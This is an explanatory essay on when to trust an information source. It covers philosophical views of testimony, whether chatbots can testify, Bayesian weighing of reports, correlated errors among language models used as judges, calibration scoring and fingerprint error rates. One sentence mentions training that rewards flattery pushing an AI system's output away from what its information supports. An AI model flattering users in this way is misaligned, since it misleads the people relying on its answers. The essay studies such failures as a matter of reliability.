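# When to trust an information source: reliability, expertise and independent audit

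## What it means to trust a source

People learn most of what they know about history, medicine, science and one another from what others tell them. Philosophers call such reports testimony. A source offers a report as true, and the hearer believes it because the source gave it. Testimony includes statements in court, but also a friend's remark that the bakery is closed and the population figures that a United Nations commission publishes. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, studies when such reports deserve belief. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the practical side of this study back to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one.

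### Competence, sincerity and reliability

A traveller arrives in a foreign city and asks a man on the street for her hotel. It is three blocks down the road, he tells her. The example appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, and its interest lies in how little she has to go on. She cannot check the answer without acting on it. (Had she asked which of two ferries was seaworthy, even that check would come too late.)

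A source's answer is worth having only if the source is both competent and sincere. Competence is the ability to find out the truth about the question at hand, and sincerity is the disposition to report what one takes to be true. Suppose a woman asks a stranger the way to her hotel. A kind man who has confused two hotels will send her to the wrong place, and so will a thief who knows the street but wants to lure her into an alley. Competence and sincerity need different checks, since a test of the man's knowledge of the city would not reveal his intentions.

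Reliability, the result the hearer cares about, is how often a source's reports of a given kind are true under stated conditions. The kind of report matters because most people are more accurate about the music they like than about politics, so a single figure for a person's reliability would mislead. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gives a case that shows why the conditions matter too. A creationist schoolteacher who has read the textbooks teaches her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, which she doesn't believe, because the school board requires it. Her lesson is still dependably true, and Lackey holds that the children come to know it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, Robert Audi disagrees because the pupils are taking the word of someone who will deceive them when her job depends on it. Whoever is right about knowledge,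 Audi's objection matters in practice because the teacher's reliability depends on the board. If the board were replaced, her reports might change overnight, whereas a competent teacher who believed the lesson would have her own reason to keep giving it.

A source also conveys how sure it is. We can judge this by its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated source states 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. If the man in the street tells one tourist "three blocks, certainly" and the next "three blocks, I think", the difference helps them only if he is right more often when he says he is certain.

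The points so far apply to instruments as well as speakers. But trusting a speaker means relying on their sincerity as well as their competence, and the question of sincerity doesn't arise for a thermometer. Some philosophers, including Paul Faulkner, conclude that testimony needs closer scrutiny than perception because people can lie and objects cannot. Christopher Green answers that people can also deceive us through objects, for example by sticking a fake picture on the end of a telescope. He is right, but the question of sincerity then concerns whoever had access to the telescope. Similarly, a customer who reads a thermometer in a shop that sells heaters has reason to ask whether the shopkeeper is honest.

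Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defend the assurance view, which holds that trusting a speaker differs in kind from weighing evidence. On this view, a person who tells you something offers you a guarantee, which supports your belief without being evidence. Lackey objects with the case of an eavesdropper. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears without either of you noticing her. Your friend assured only you, but if Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do, her belief seems just as good as yours. The guarantee may well give you a right to complain if the shop turns out to be shut, but it is hard to see how it makes the shop more likely to be open.

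### Who carries the burden

The traveller knows nothing about the man she asked. The oldest dispute in this field is whether she may believe him anyway. David Hume argued in 1748 that our confidence in witnesses rests on "our observation of the veracity of human testimony", that is, on having found people right before. Philosophers call this position reductionism, because it reduces the authority of testimony to perception, memory and inference. Its modern defenders say a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on other testimony. Global reductionists look for reasons to trust testimony in general. Elizabeth Fricker thinks testimony is too varied for that, so she looks for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular subject and occasion.

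Non-reductionists such as C. A. J. Coady, Tyler Burge and Richard Foley instead hold that the traveller may believe the man by default and needs a reason only to refuse. Under Burge's Acceptance Principle, a hearer who understands a statement presented as true is entitled to accept it "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Burge thinks this entitlement holds prior to any experience of speakers, so it does not rest on findings about how honest people are. Foley similarly grants other people a "fundamental" authority over our opinions, even when we know nothing special about them. He contrasts this with the "derivative" authority that comes from knowing that someone is well placed to judge.

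The best argument for the default is that no one can meet Hume's demand. If I check Alice's word by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, I soon go in a circle or run out of people. Few of us have personally confirmed much of what we believe about biology or ancient Greece. Children are even less able to check what they are told. Alvin Plantinga imagines a five-year-old who believes his father that Australia is a large country, without first consulting his father's record. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, observed that if credulity came from experience, it would grow with experience, but it is strongest in small children and experience reduces it.

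Reductionists have answers. James Van Cleve points out that he has checked thousands of small reports, such as being told there was beer in the fridge and finding it there. He argues that what counts is how many of those checks came out well, even if he has checked only a small share of the reports he has heard. Goldman suggests that even a small child has useful evidence, because the first statements she hears are about things like the cat in front of her, which she can see and can tell the speaker sees too. These replies partly answer the objection, but a long run of accurate reports about everyday things supports believing the next report of that kind, and is a weak basis for believing what a stranger says about quantum mechanics.

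The strongest argument on the other side is that non-reductionism permits gullibility. If a hearer needs no positive reason to believe what she is told, she may believe an anonymous blogger as long as she has no reason to doubt him. In Lackey's example, you find a notebook dropped by aliens, apparently written in English, which records that tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no reason to doubt it, but you also have no reason to think that aliens use these words as we do, or that they are not joking. Most people feel that believing the notebook would be rash, though a determined non-reductionist can reply that the real vice is refusing to believe it.

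Burge and Coady both tried to justify trusting testimony by default. Burge argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational mind, and that reason is a guide to truth. Critics ask why a hearer may assume that the speaker's reason is working properly, since Burge's argument would apply equally in a world where it usually was not. Coady argues that we could never interpret a foreign language, or a Martian one, without assuming that its speakers mostly describe their surroundings correctly, so testimony we can understand must be generally reliable. Peter Graham objects by imagining honest people who understand each other perfectly but whose memories are so poor that most of what they say about anything out of sight is false. Even if either argument succeeded, it would apply only to speakers in general, and the traveller wants to know whether the man in front of her is reliable.

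Reductionists and non-reductionists differ less in practice than their slogans suggest. Fricker says that a hearer who does not watch for signs of untrustworthiness is gullible. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson reply that a non-reductionist can require the same watchfulness, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to say what substantive disagreement then remains. More worrying for both camps, work in social psychology suggests that people are not very good at noticing when a particular statement is false, though some researchers read the evidence the other way. If people do often miss false statements, watching the speaker's face is a poor safeguard on either view, and a careful hearer will want evidence from outside the conversation.

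Lackey's own view places conditions on both the hearer and the speaker. The hearer needs some positive reasons, but only ones strong enough that believing the speaker is not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. This lets children learn from their parents and rules out trusting the alien notebook. An example from David Barnett, which he aimed at theories that rest everything on reliability, also shows a problem for Lackey's view. Rebecca tells you that traffic is bad on one motorway, and Umar tells you that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar is not, but you have no inkling of this. Lackey's condition on speakers seems to commit her to saying that you may believe Rebecca but not Umar. That may be correct about which belief is in better standing, but it does not help you choose a route, because you cannot detect the difference in their reliability.

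### What the hearer learns about the speaker

Goldman declines to settle the dispute, and his reasons are a good guide to what matters. If a passer-by utters a sophisticated mathematical proposition that you understand but have never thought about, it makes a great difference whether he is a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old child. Or suppose you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. You may believe him, whether by Burge's principle or by Hume's. But if you open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded and not facing the road, you lose whatever entitlement you had to believe him.

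Non-reductionists can accommodate both cases, as Goldman allows. They can say that the professor's standing strengthens the default and the blindfold defeats it. But then the facts about the speaker are doing nearly all the work. And when two speakers contradict each other, the default is "of no help whatever": it entitles the hearer to believe each of them, and she cannot believe both. What she should think then depends on what she can find out about their ability and opportunity to know, and about their honesty. (Goldman goes on to describe five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts.)

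Goldman's comparison with a jury shows how a layperson can assess a source without being able to assess what the source says. A juror did not see the crime and has no opinion of her own about who committed it, but she can still learn that one witness was in another town that evening, or that the other cannot read a number plate at ten metres. Goldman is answering John Hardwig, who had described a layperson's reliance on experts as necessarily blind. The juror's reliance is partial and fallible, but she has reasons for it that do not come from the witnesses' own assurances.

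### Whether an AI system can testify

All these arguments assume that the source is a person, but a chatbot's answer also looks like testimony, is fluent and often concerns something the user cannot check. The usual starting point is the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between an informant and a mere source of information. An informant is someone who tells you things, and whom you can question, challenge and hold to standards. A mere source of information is a state of affairs from which you can read something off, as you read the temperature off a thermometer or a tree's age off its rings.

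Petruzella's *The Inconsistency Critique* (2025) argues that ordinary users already treat AI systems as informants. They push back on answers, accept "you're right, I was mistaken" as a correction, and get irritated by evasive replies, none of which they would do with a thermometer. Petruzella considers users inconsistent because they stop treating a system as an informant as soon as it describes its own inner states. The argument is persuasive about what users do, but it leaves open what the systems are, so people could still be mistaken to argue with chatbots. Petruzella acknowledges that his claim is about practice.

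Several philosophers think that machine output is not real testimony. In her talk *Real and Fake Testimony*, Elizabeth Fricker (2023) classes the output of Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT as fake testimony, which mimics an intentional act of communication without being one. She leaves open whether this difference changes how such output can spread information. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) go further in *The Testimony Gap*, arguing that machines cannot assert anything and that their outputs give no reason for belief unless some person accepts responsibility for them. Following Robert Brandom, they hold that asserting a claim means taking on a responsibility to defend it with reasons. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no thought of leaving, has not grasped what such a claim commits one to. They argue that nobody can hold a machine responsible, because nothing would count as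 punishing it or as its remorse.

The conclusion sounds too strong. A thermometer takes no responsibility for its readings either, yet a low reading is a good reason to take a coat. Perhaps Sparrow and Flenady can reply that a reading enters our reasoning only when somebody draws a conclusion from it and takes responsibility for that conclusion. But a user can do the same with a chatbot's output, given a record of how often such output is right. If Brandom is correct, Sparrow and Flenady's argument does establish the narrower but still useful point that nobody can simply take a machine's word. Unless a person takes responsibility for the output, the user has to treat it as a reading, like a thermometer's.

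In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A language model that has only learned to continue text does not meet the first requirement. Further training might give its outputs that function, but it is not obvious how training could make the system answerable to anybody.

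On the other side, Williams and Bayne (2024) argue in *Chatting with Bots* that philosophers should take seriously the thesis that some chatbot output is assertion, though they grant that the objections carry weight. Green had argued much earlier that machines can testify. When a computer-generated voice calls to report suspicious activity on your credit card, you surely learn something from it, just as you would from a human clerk. (Sparrow and Flenady can answer that the bank is speaking through the machine. A chatbot's answer that no company will vouch for is a harder case for everyone.) Lackey's definition of testimony also supports Green's view. She separates what a speaker intends to convey from what a hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey, and a hearer can learn from the words whatever intention, if any, lay behind them.

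Much of this disagreement concerns the word "testimony", and some recent work sets it aside. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes to model AI systems as testifiers without claiming that they are, as a physicist may model a gas as billiard balls. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, do not assume that a system believes anything, and ask only whether its outputs work as a trustworthy speaker's would. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, similarly require AI systems to demonstrate competence, set out their reasoning so that others can show it to be wrong, and behave honestly, which includes admitting the limits of their knowledge, all "regardless of their internal states".

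So competence and calibration matter whichever view is right. A source that cannot find out the truth is no use as an informant or as an instrument. Sincerity needs restating for a system that may have no beliefs, but the worry behind it remains, because something such as training that rewards flattery may push the output away from what the system's own information supports. Craig's account of the good informant also requires a detectable sign by which the inquirer can judge whether to rely on the source, and Karnatak and colleagues adopt this requirement. In the traffic example, Rebecca was reliable but lacked such a sign, so nobody could tell.

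An AI system's statements about itself show how these conditions can fail even when the statements are fluent. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced chatbots' standard denial of consciousness to the small, hand-picked set of example dialogues that developers used after initial training. The denial was common there but almost absent from the much larger body of text on which the models first trained. For such a statement to count as evidence, Šekrst proposes, roughly, that its words must pick out the state in question (reference) and that the state must help to produce them (causation). A denial copied from example dialogues may be true, but the system would have given the same answer if it were false. Petruzella concludes that training a system to affirm consciousness, or to profess uncertainty, would make those answers unreliable too. Asking the system again doesn't help, because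 the problem is how the answer was produced.

### The order of the steps

A hearer who wants to know whether a source meets these conditions can work roughly from what she can do alone to what she must leave to others. She starts with the report itself and decides how much it should change her beliefs. If the source has answered similar questions before, and she can check those answers, she measures its record. If she lacks the knowledge to check them, she has to judge the expert by indirect signs, as the juror does. If she cannot examine the source herself, she needs an auditor who has reason to tell the truth. Someone must then decide how much of the source the auditor may see, because that limits what the auditor can find. She also has to work out what the findings establish, which may be less than their headline. If nobody will let an auditor in, or the system is no longer running, she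 must decide what to believe without access.

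## How much a report should change your mind

Suppose a friend looks at a wild mushroom you picked and says it is a death cap, a species that can kill. From earlier outings, you know that she says this of 90% of the death caps she sees, but also of 10% of the harmless mushrooms. The chance that she is right this time depends on both her record and how common death caps are where you picked the mushroom.

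### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, combines the two facts. It is simplest in terms of odds, that is, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Your friend's ratio is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

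*odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio*

In a wood where half the mushrooms that look like this are death caps, her warning raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, a 90% chance. In a wood where only one in a hundred is a death cap, the same warning raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, or about 8%. Of 1,000 such mushrooms in the second wood, 10 are death caps, and she flags 9 of them. She also flags 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so only 9 of her 108 warnings are right.

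A man who calls every mushroom a death cap never misses one, but you learn nothing from him. He says the same thing whether or not it is true, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who is nearly always wrong is more useful, because you can believe the opposite of what they say.

A "no" has its own ratio. When your friend says a mushroom is harmless, the ratio is 10% divided by 90%, or one ninth, and a 50% chance of a death cap falls to 10%. The two answers need not be equally informative. A nervous picker who flags every death cap and half the harmless mushrooms has a ratio of only 2 when he says yes, but his "no" settles the matter. (The same arithmetic applies to a clean audit and to a refusal to allow one, and a later section explains how to estimate the two rates from past answers.)

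### Hume, Price and the lottery

David Hume saw in "Of Miracles" (1748), before Bayes's work appeared, that the rarity of an event counts against a report of it. He says we should weigh our experience of how reliable witnesses are against our experience of how nature behaves, and side with the stronger. He concludes that no testimony can establish a miracle unless it would be "more miraculous" for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened.

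Hume's maxim is good advice for a simple yes-or-no question. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, gives the example of a genetic condition that affects one person in a million and a test for it that is right 99.9% of the time. The test is far more likely to err than a person is to have the condition, so by Hume's maxim we should not believe a positive result. This is the right conclusion, because only about one positive in a thousand is correct. Millican credits Hume with spotting what we now call the base rate fallacy, which is focusing on the test and forgetting how rare the condition is.

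Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, thought Hume's maxim was absurd. According to *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018), Price wrote about half of Bayes's famous essay and took up the work to refute Hume. He pointed out that we believe reports of very improbable things every day. For example, a newspaper that is right 99% of the time might report that ticket 4,127 has won a lottery with 10,000 tickets. That ticket had a one in 10,000 chance of winning, while the newspaper has a one in 100 chance of being wrong. Hume's maxim therefore implies that we should reject a report we would ordinarily believe.

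Suppose a newspaper that is right 99% of the time reports that ticket 4,127 won a lottery with 10,000 tickets. Bayes' rule shows why readers should believe it. Over a million draws, ticket 4,127 wins about 100 times, and the newspaper correctly names it in 99 of them. The ticket loses the other 999,900 draws, and the newspaper gets 9,999 of those wrong. If the errors fall evenly on the 9,999 losing tickets, only about one of them names 4,127. So the ticket really won in 99 of the 100 draws in which the newspaper names it, and readers should be 99% confident in the report. The likelihood ratio is nearly a million, enough to overcome odds of 9,999 to 1 against the ticket. According to Millican, Hume mistakenly compared the probability of the event with the chance of any error, when he needed the chance of this particular false report.

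Price then went too far the other way, claiming that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth". He imagined an honest witness who is wrong one time in ten and who reports that somebody, choosing in the dark, has drawn the only black ball from a heap with 99 white ones. Price held that this report deserves 90% belief. But the heap poses the same problem as the second mushroom wood, and if the witness is wrong equally often about white and black balls, the right figure is 8%. Earman makes the same correction in *Hume's Abject Failure*, using an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones, where a 90% reliable report of "white" is true one time in 112. With only two colours, every mistake about a black ball is a report of "white", whereas mistakes about a lottery are spread over thousands of numbers.

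So the difference between a miracle report and a lottery report lies in how false reports are distributed, not in rarity alone. If nobody walked across the lake, a deluded or dishonest witness is still more likely to say that someone did than to report any one of ten thousand other things that might have happened there, because people love wonders and, as Hume observed, a man may be greatly tempted to pass for a prophet. The lottery report would be just as weak if the newspaper's errors favoured one ticket. Suppose the clerk who makes the errors holds ticket 4,127, and all his errors name it. The newspaper is still right 99% of the time, but it now names 4,127 falsely 9,999 times for every 99 times it does so truly, so a report that 4,127 won deserves about 1% belief.

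Price says that if a company has bet on a certain number, a man who knows of the bet and reports that number will not easily be believed, while a stranger who has never heard of it will. He hoped to show that the Apostles were like the stranger. Earman has no sympathy for the Christian conclusion, but he denies that Hume can dismiss the case in advance. Any fallible witness could tell some story too improbable to accept on her word, but for any story with some chance of being true, there is a possible witness reliable enough to establish it. Millican therefore revises Hume's maxim. In his version, a report makes an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of that event would be less probable than the event itself. This seems right, but it helps Hume much less than he wanted, because we then have to find out how often people tell that particular story falsely.

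In another of Price's examples, a newspaper carries nine uncommon items, such as a hundredth birthday, a death by lightning and a birth of triplets, and such items in this newspaper prove true two times in three. Six of the nine are therefore true, so it would be wrong to reject them all because each event is rarer than a mistake. Price's figure is the share of the reports that prove true, so it already takes the rarity of the events into account, and marking the reports down again would count that rarity twice. The share also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Your friend's warnings, for example, are 90% true in one wood and 8% true in the other, although her eyesight is the same in both.

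### A source you know nothing about

Often you do not know the source's ratio. A stranger in the woods who tells you that your mushroom is a death cap may be an expert or may be guessing. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, modelled this situation with laboratory instruments in mind. In their model, a source is either reliable and always gives the right answer, or unreliable and answers at random. The hearer starts with some degree of belief in the claim and in the source's reliability, and each report changes both.

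An unlikely report can raise your belief in the claim while lowering your belief in the person who made it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the mushroom is a death cap and a 50% chance that the stranger is an expert, and you assume that if he is guessing, he says yes half the time. In 200 such encounters, he would be an expert in 100 and say yes only to the 10 death caps. In the other 100 he would guess, saying yes 50 times and being right in 5 of them. The mushroom is a death cap in 15 of the 60 cases where he says yes, so your belief in the claim rises from 10% to 25%. He is an expert in only 10 of those 60 cases, so your belief that he is an expert falls from 50% to about 17%.

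If other strangers come along separately and say the same, both beliefs recover:

| Strangers who have independently said yes | Belief that it is a death cap | Belief that any one of them is an expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% |

If the first stranger had said the mushroom was harmless, as you already thought, your belief that he was an expert would have risen to 64%. In this model, people gain credibility by agreeing with you. That is reasonable if your starting beliefs are reasonable, but if they are badly wrong, you will distrust the people who could correct you. One remedy is to test the stranger on a mushroom you can already identify. If he correctly calls a harmless one harmless, your belief in his expertise rises to 67%, and his later warning about the other mushroom raises your belief that it is poisonous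 from 10% to 36%, instead of 25%. Asking him twice about the same mushroom would help just as much if a guesser made a fresh guess each time, but a real guesser will usually repeat his first answer.

Some unreliable sources lie rather than guess. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that the model treats unreliable sources as randomisers and compares only fully independent sources with others. The first restriction matters a good deal when the source is a person. If the stranger is equally likely to be an honest expert or an expert who always lies, his answer has a ratio of 1 and you learn nothing from it, however much he knows. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) compares the Bovens and Hartmann model with a rival by Erik Olsson and finds that such models "differ subtly in assumptions and resulting behavior".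 A hearer who suspects deceit should therefore not use the numbers in the table.

### When several sources agree

In the wood where one mushroom in a hundred is a death cap, a warning from the friend with the ratio of 9 raised the chance to 8%. If another friend with the same record looks at the mushroom and also says "death cap", you multiply the odds by 9 again. They become 81 to 99, or 45%, and a third such warning would raise the chance to 88%. Agreement among moderately good sources can therefore establish something quite improbable. Even Hume allowed that if travellers from every country brought back the same tradition of eight days' darkness over the whole earth, we ought to believe it.

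The multiplication is correct only if one friend's yes doesn't make the other's more likely when the mushroom is a death cap, and likewise when it is harmless. The friends will still tend to agree, because both are judging the same mushroom. But if the second friend just repeats what the first one said, she would have said it whether or not it was true, so her ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 8%.

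Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is. To prove this, Goldman compares how likely a follower is to share the guru's belief in a claim when the claim is true and when it is false. For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so they cancel. They also cancel for a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as he is no more likely to agree when the guru is right. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if all four merely passed it on.

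A second source can add evidence even after listening to the first. Goldman's example is a person who hears the first expert's reasons, thinks of objections the expert had missed, and agrees only after answering them. In the mushroom case, a second friend who always endorses a correct warning but would catch half the false ones has a ratio of 2. That friend's agreement raises the 8% to about 15%, which is useful but still far below 45%.

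When we don't know how sources are connected, it seems we shouldn't assume they are independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may do so until we learn otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third party, even if they have never met. Your two friends, for example, may have reached their verdicts on different days but learned about mushrooms from the same field guide, which had a misleading picture.

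Earman discusses an anonymous essay of 1699 in which *N* witnesses who each give an "assurance" of *a* together give an assurance of 1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*N*</sup>. By this formula, fifty witnesses with an assurance of 10% each would make an event 99.5% certain. Earman calls the reasoning seductive but potentially misleading. If *a* is how often a witness answers a yes-or-no question correctly, a witness at 10% is wrong 90% of the time, and each additional witness who agrees should make us more doubtful.

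### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Many people now check one AI system's answer by asking another, and developers use language models to grade other models' work on a large scale. How much this helps depends on whether the models make mistakes independently. Even models from rival companies learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes.

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that the problem will persist as models improve. When Kim and colleagues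 used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

Later studies found the same in different subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' predictions on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, versus a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work.

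In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much information is lost when judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors overlapped so much that all nine together carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Unanimity was still some evidence that an answer was right, since a typical judge on the panel was right only about 68% of the time over all the items, though some of that difference must come from the unanimous items being easier.

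One might hope to escape by choosing models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on fifteen models whose weights are public, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted barely moved, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly. The reason lies in how shared errors arise. If two sources accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

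*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The correlation affects only the second term, and a less accurate partner can easily cancel the gain.

The formula also shows how much a second model's agreement adds. Suppose two models each have your friend's rates, 90% and 10%, and their errors are equally correlated on death caps and harmless mushrooms. If the correlation is 0.36, two warnings together have a ratio of about 20 instead of 81, and they raise the probability of the 1% claim to 17%. If the correlation is 0.26, they raise it to 20%. Both figures are closer to the 8% you would get if the second model copied the first than to the 45% you would get from two independent friends.

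Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. An evaluator asks both models whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to each question, they share at least one error, because the two answers contradict each other. The check misses cases where both models confidently answer both questions wrong, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones.

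Adding more models also has a limit. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave a mathematics test to 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of mid-2026, and all of them failed the same 5.2% of the problems. That is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But no method of choosing among the models' answers can find the right one when all of them are wrong, and Chen proves that the correlations between pairs of models, which most researchers report, are not enough to determine how often all the models fail together.

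### How sure to be before acting

An 8% chance that the mushroom is a death cap means that it is probably harmless. You should still throw it away. The degree of belief you need before acting depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Heeding a false warning costs you a mushroom, and ignoring a true one may cost you your life. It makes sense to act on a claim when

*odds that the claim is true > cost of acting if it is false ÷ cost of not acting if it is true*

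At 8% the odds are 1 to 11, so you should heed the warning if dying would be more than eleven times as bad as wasting a mushroom. If you are thinking of publicly accusing the grocer who sold it to you, and you judge that a false accusation would be nineteen times as bad as letting a guilty grocer off, you need odds of 19 to 1, or 95% belief. You would need warnings from four independent friends to get from 1% to at least 95%.

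You can use the same comparison to decide whether to seek another opinion. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, you should act once your confidence in the claim passes 50%. One friend's report has raised it to 8%, and a second could raise it to at most 45%, so asking only one more friend cannot change what you do, but asking two more could.

You need much stronger evidence that something is safe when a mistake would be fatal. If your friend had said that the mushroom in the second wood was harmless, the chance of a death cap would fall from 1% to about one in 900, which is still far too high to eat it. If you would eat it only at a risk below one in a million, you need five friends to tell you independently that it is safe. But if they all learned from the same field guide, and it would mislead all of them about one death cap in a thousand, the risk can't fall below about one in 100,000,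 however many friends you ask.

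## Measuring reliability from past answers

In the mushroom examples, we assumed your friend's rates were 90% and 10%. To find such rates for a real person or machine, you need past answers you can check.

### Setting up a test

The first step is to choose a kind of question narrow enough to test, such as whether a fresh mushroom is a death cap. Asking whether someone knows mushrooms is too broad, since she may do well with fresh specimens and badly with photographs. The next step is to collect cases whose answers are known from something better than her opinion, such as a laboratory. She must not have seen the cases before, because pictures from the field guide she learned from would show only how well she remembers the book.

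Your friend can make two kinds of mistake, and it helps to score them separately. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless mushrooms that she calls death caps, and the false-negative rate is the share of death caps that she calls harmless. A single accuracy figure can be worthless. If one mushroom in a hundred is a death cap, someone who calls every mushroom harmless is right 99% of the time but misses every death cap. People also confuse the false-positive rate with the share of warnings that are false. Your friend's false-positive rate is 10% in both woods, but most of her warnings in the second wood are false.

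The score needs a margin of error, since anyone can be lucky in a short test. It is also less informative if the mushroom in your hand is unlike the ones in the test.

### How long a clean record must be

Suppose your friend looks at 300 harmless mushrooms and makes no mistakes. Her false-positive rate could still be about 1%. If it were exactly 1%, she would get through all 300 with a probability of 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, and by convention statisticians rule out only what is less likely than that. The general version is called the rule of three:

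*highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without an error*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 30 clean trials, the error rate could be as high as 10%. You would need three million trials without a mistake to show that a source errs less than once in a million cases, which is why nobody establishes that sort of safety from a record alone.

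The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, so thirty photographs of the same mushroom are closer to one trial than to thirty.

### Scoring stated confidence

Many sources give a probability instead of a yes or no. The usual way to score them is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. You write 1 if the thing was true and 0 if it was false, subtract the stated probability, square the result, and average over all the cases. Zero is a perfect score, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. (Some authors subtract the result from 1, so that higher is better.)

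Here Anna and Ben each give the probability that five mushrooms are death caps:

| Mushroom | Death cap? | Anna | Anna's penalty | Ben | Ben's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | no | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | no | 10% | 0.01 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 70% | 0.09 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | no | 60% | 0.36 | 100% | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.10 | | 0.20 |

Both favored the correct answer for four of the five mushrooms. Ben's score is twice as bad because he was certain about the one he got wrong, but five cases are far too few to say that Anna is the better judge.

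Another merit of the Brier score is that nobody can expect to improve it by misstating their confidence. If Ben thinks a mushroom is 70% likely to be a death cap and says so, his expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If he says 100% instead, it is 0.30, and if he says 50%, it is 0.25. Many other scoring rules lack this property, including those that developers commonly apply to language models.

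### What fingerprint examiners claimed and what they scored

For most of the twentieth century, courts heard fingerprint evidence from experts whom nobody had tested in this way. According to *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, people sometimes called the method "infallible" or said it had a "zero error rate", provided that an experienced examiner applied it properly. That condition makes the claim impossible to refute, because any mistake counts as a failure to apply the method properly.

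After the Madrid train bombings in 2004, police found a bag of detonators, and the FBI matched a fingerprint from it to an American named Brandon Mayfield. Cole recounts in *More than zero* that, according to the government's affidavit, the examiner considered the match "a 100% identification", and a supervisor had verified it. The print was someone else's. An FBI review committee then recommended measuring how often examiners are wrong.

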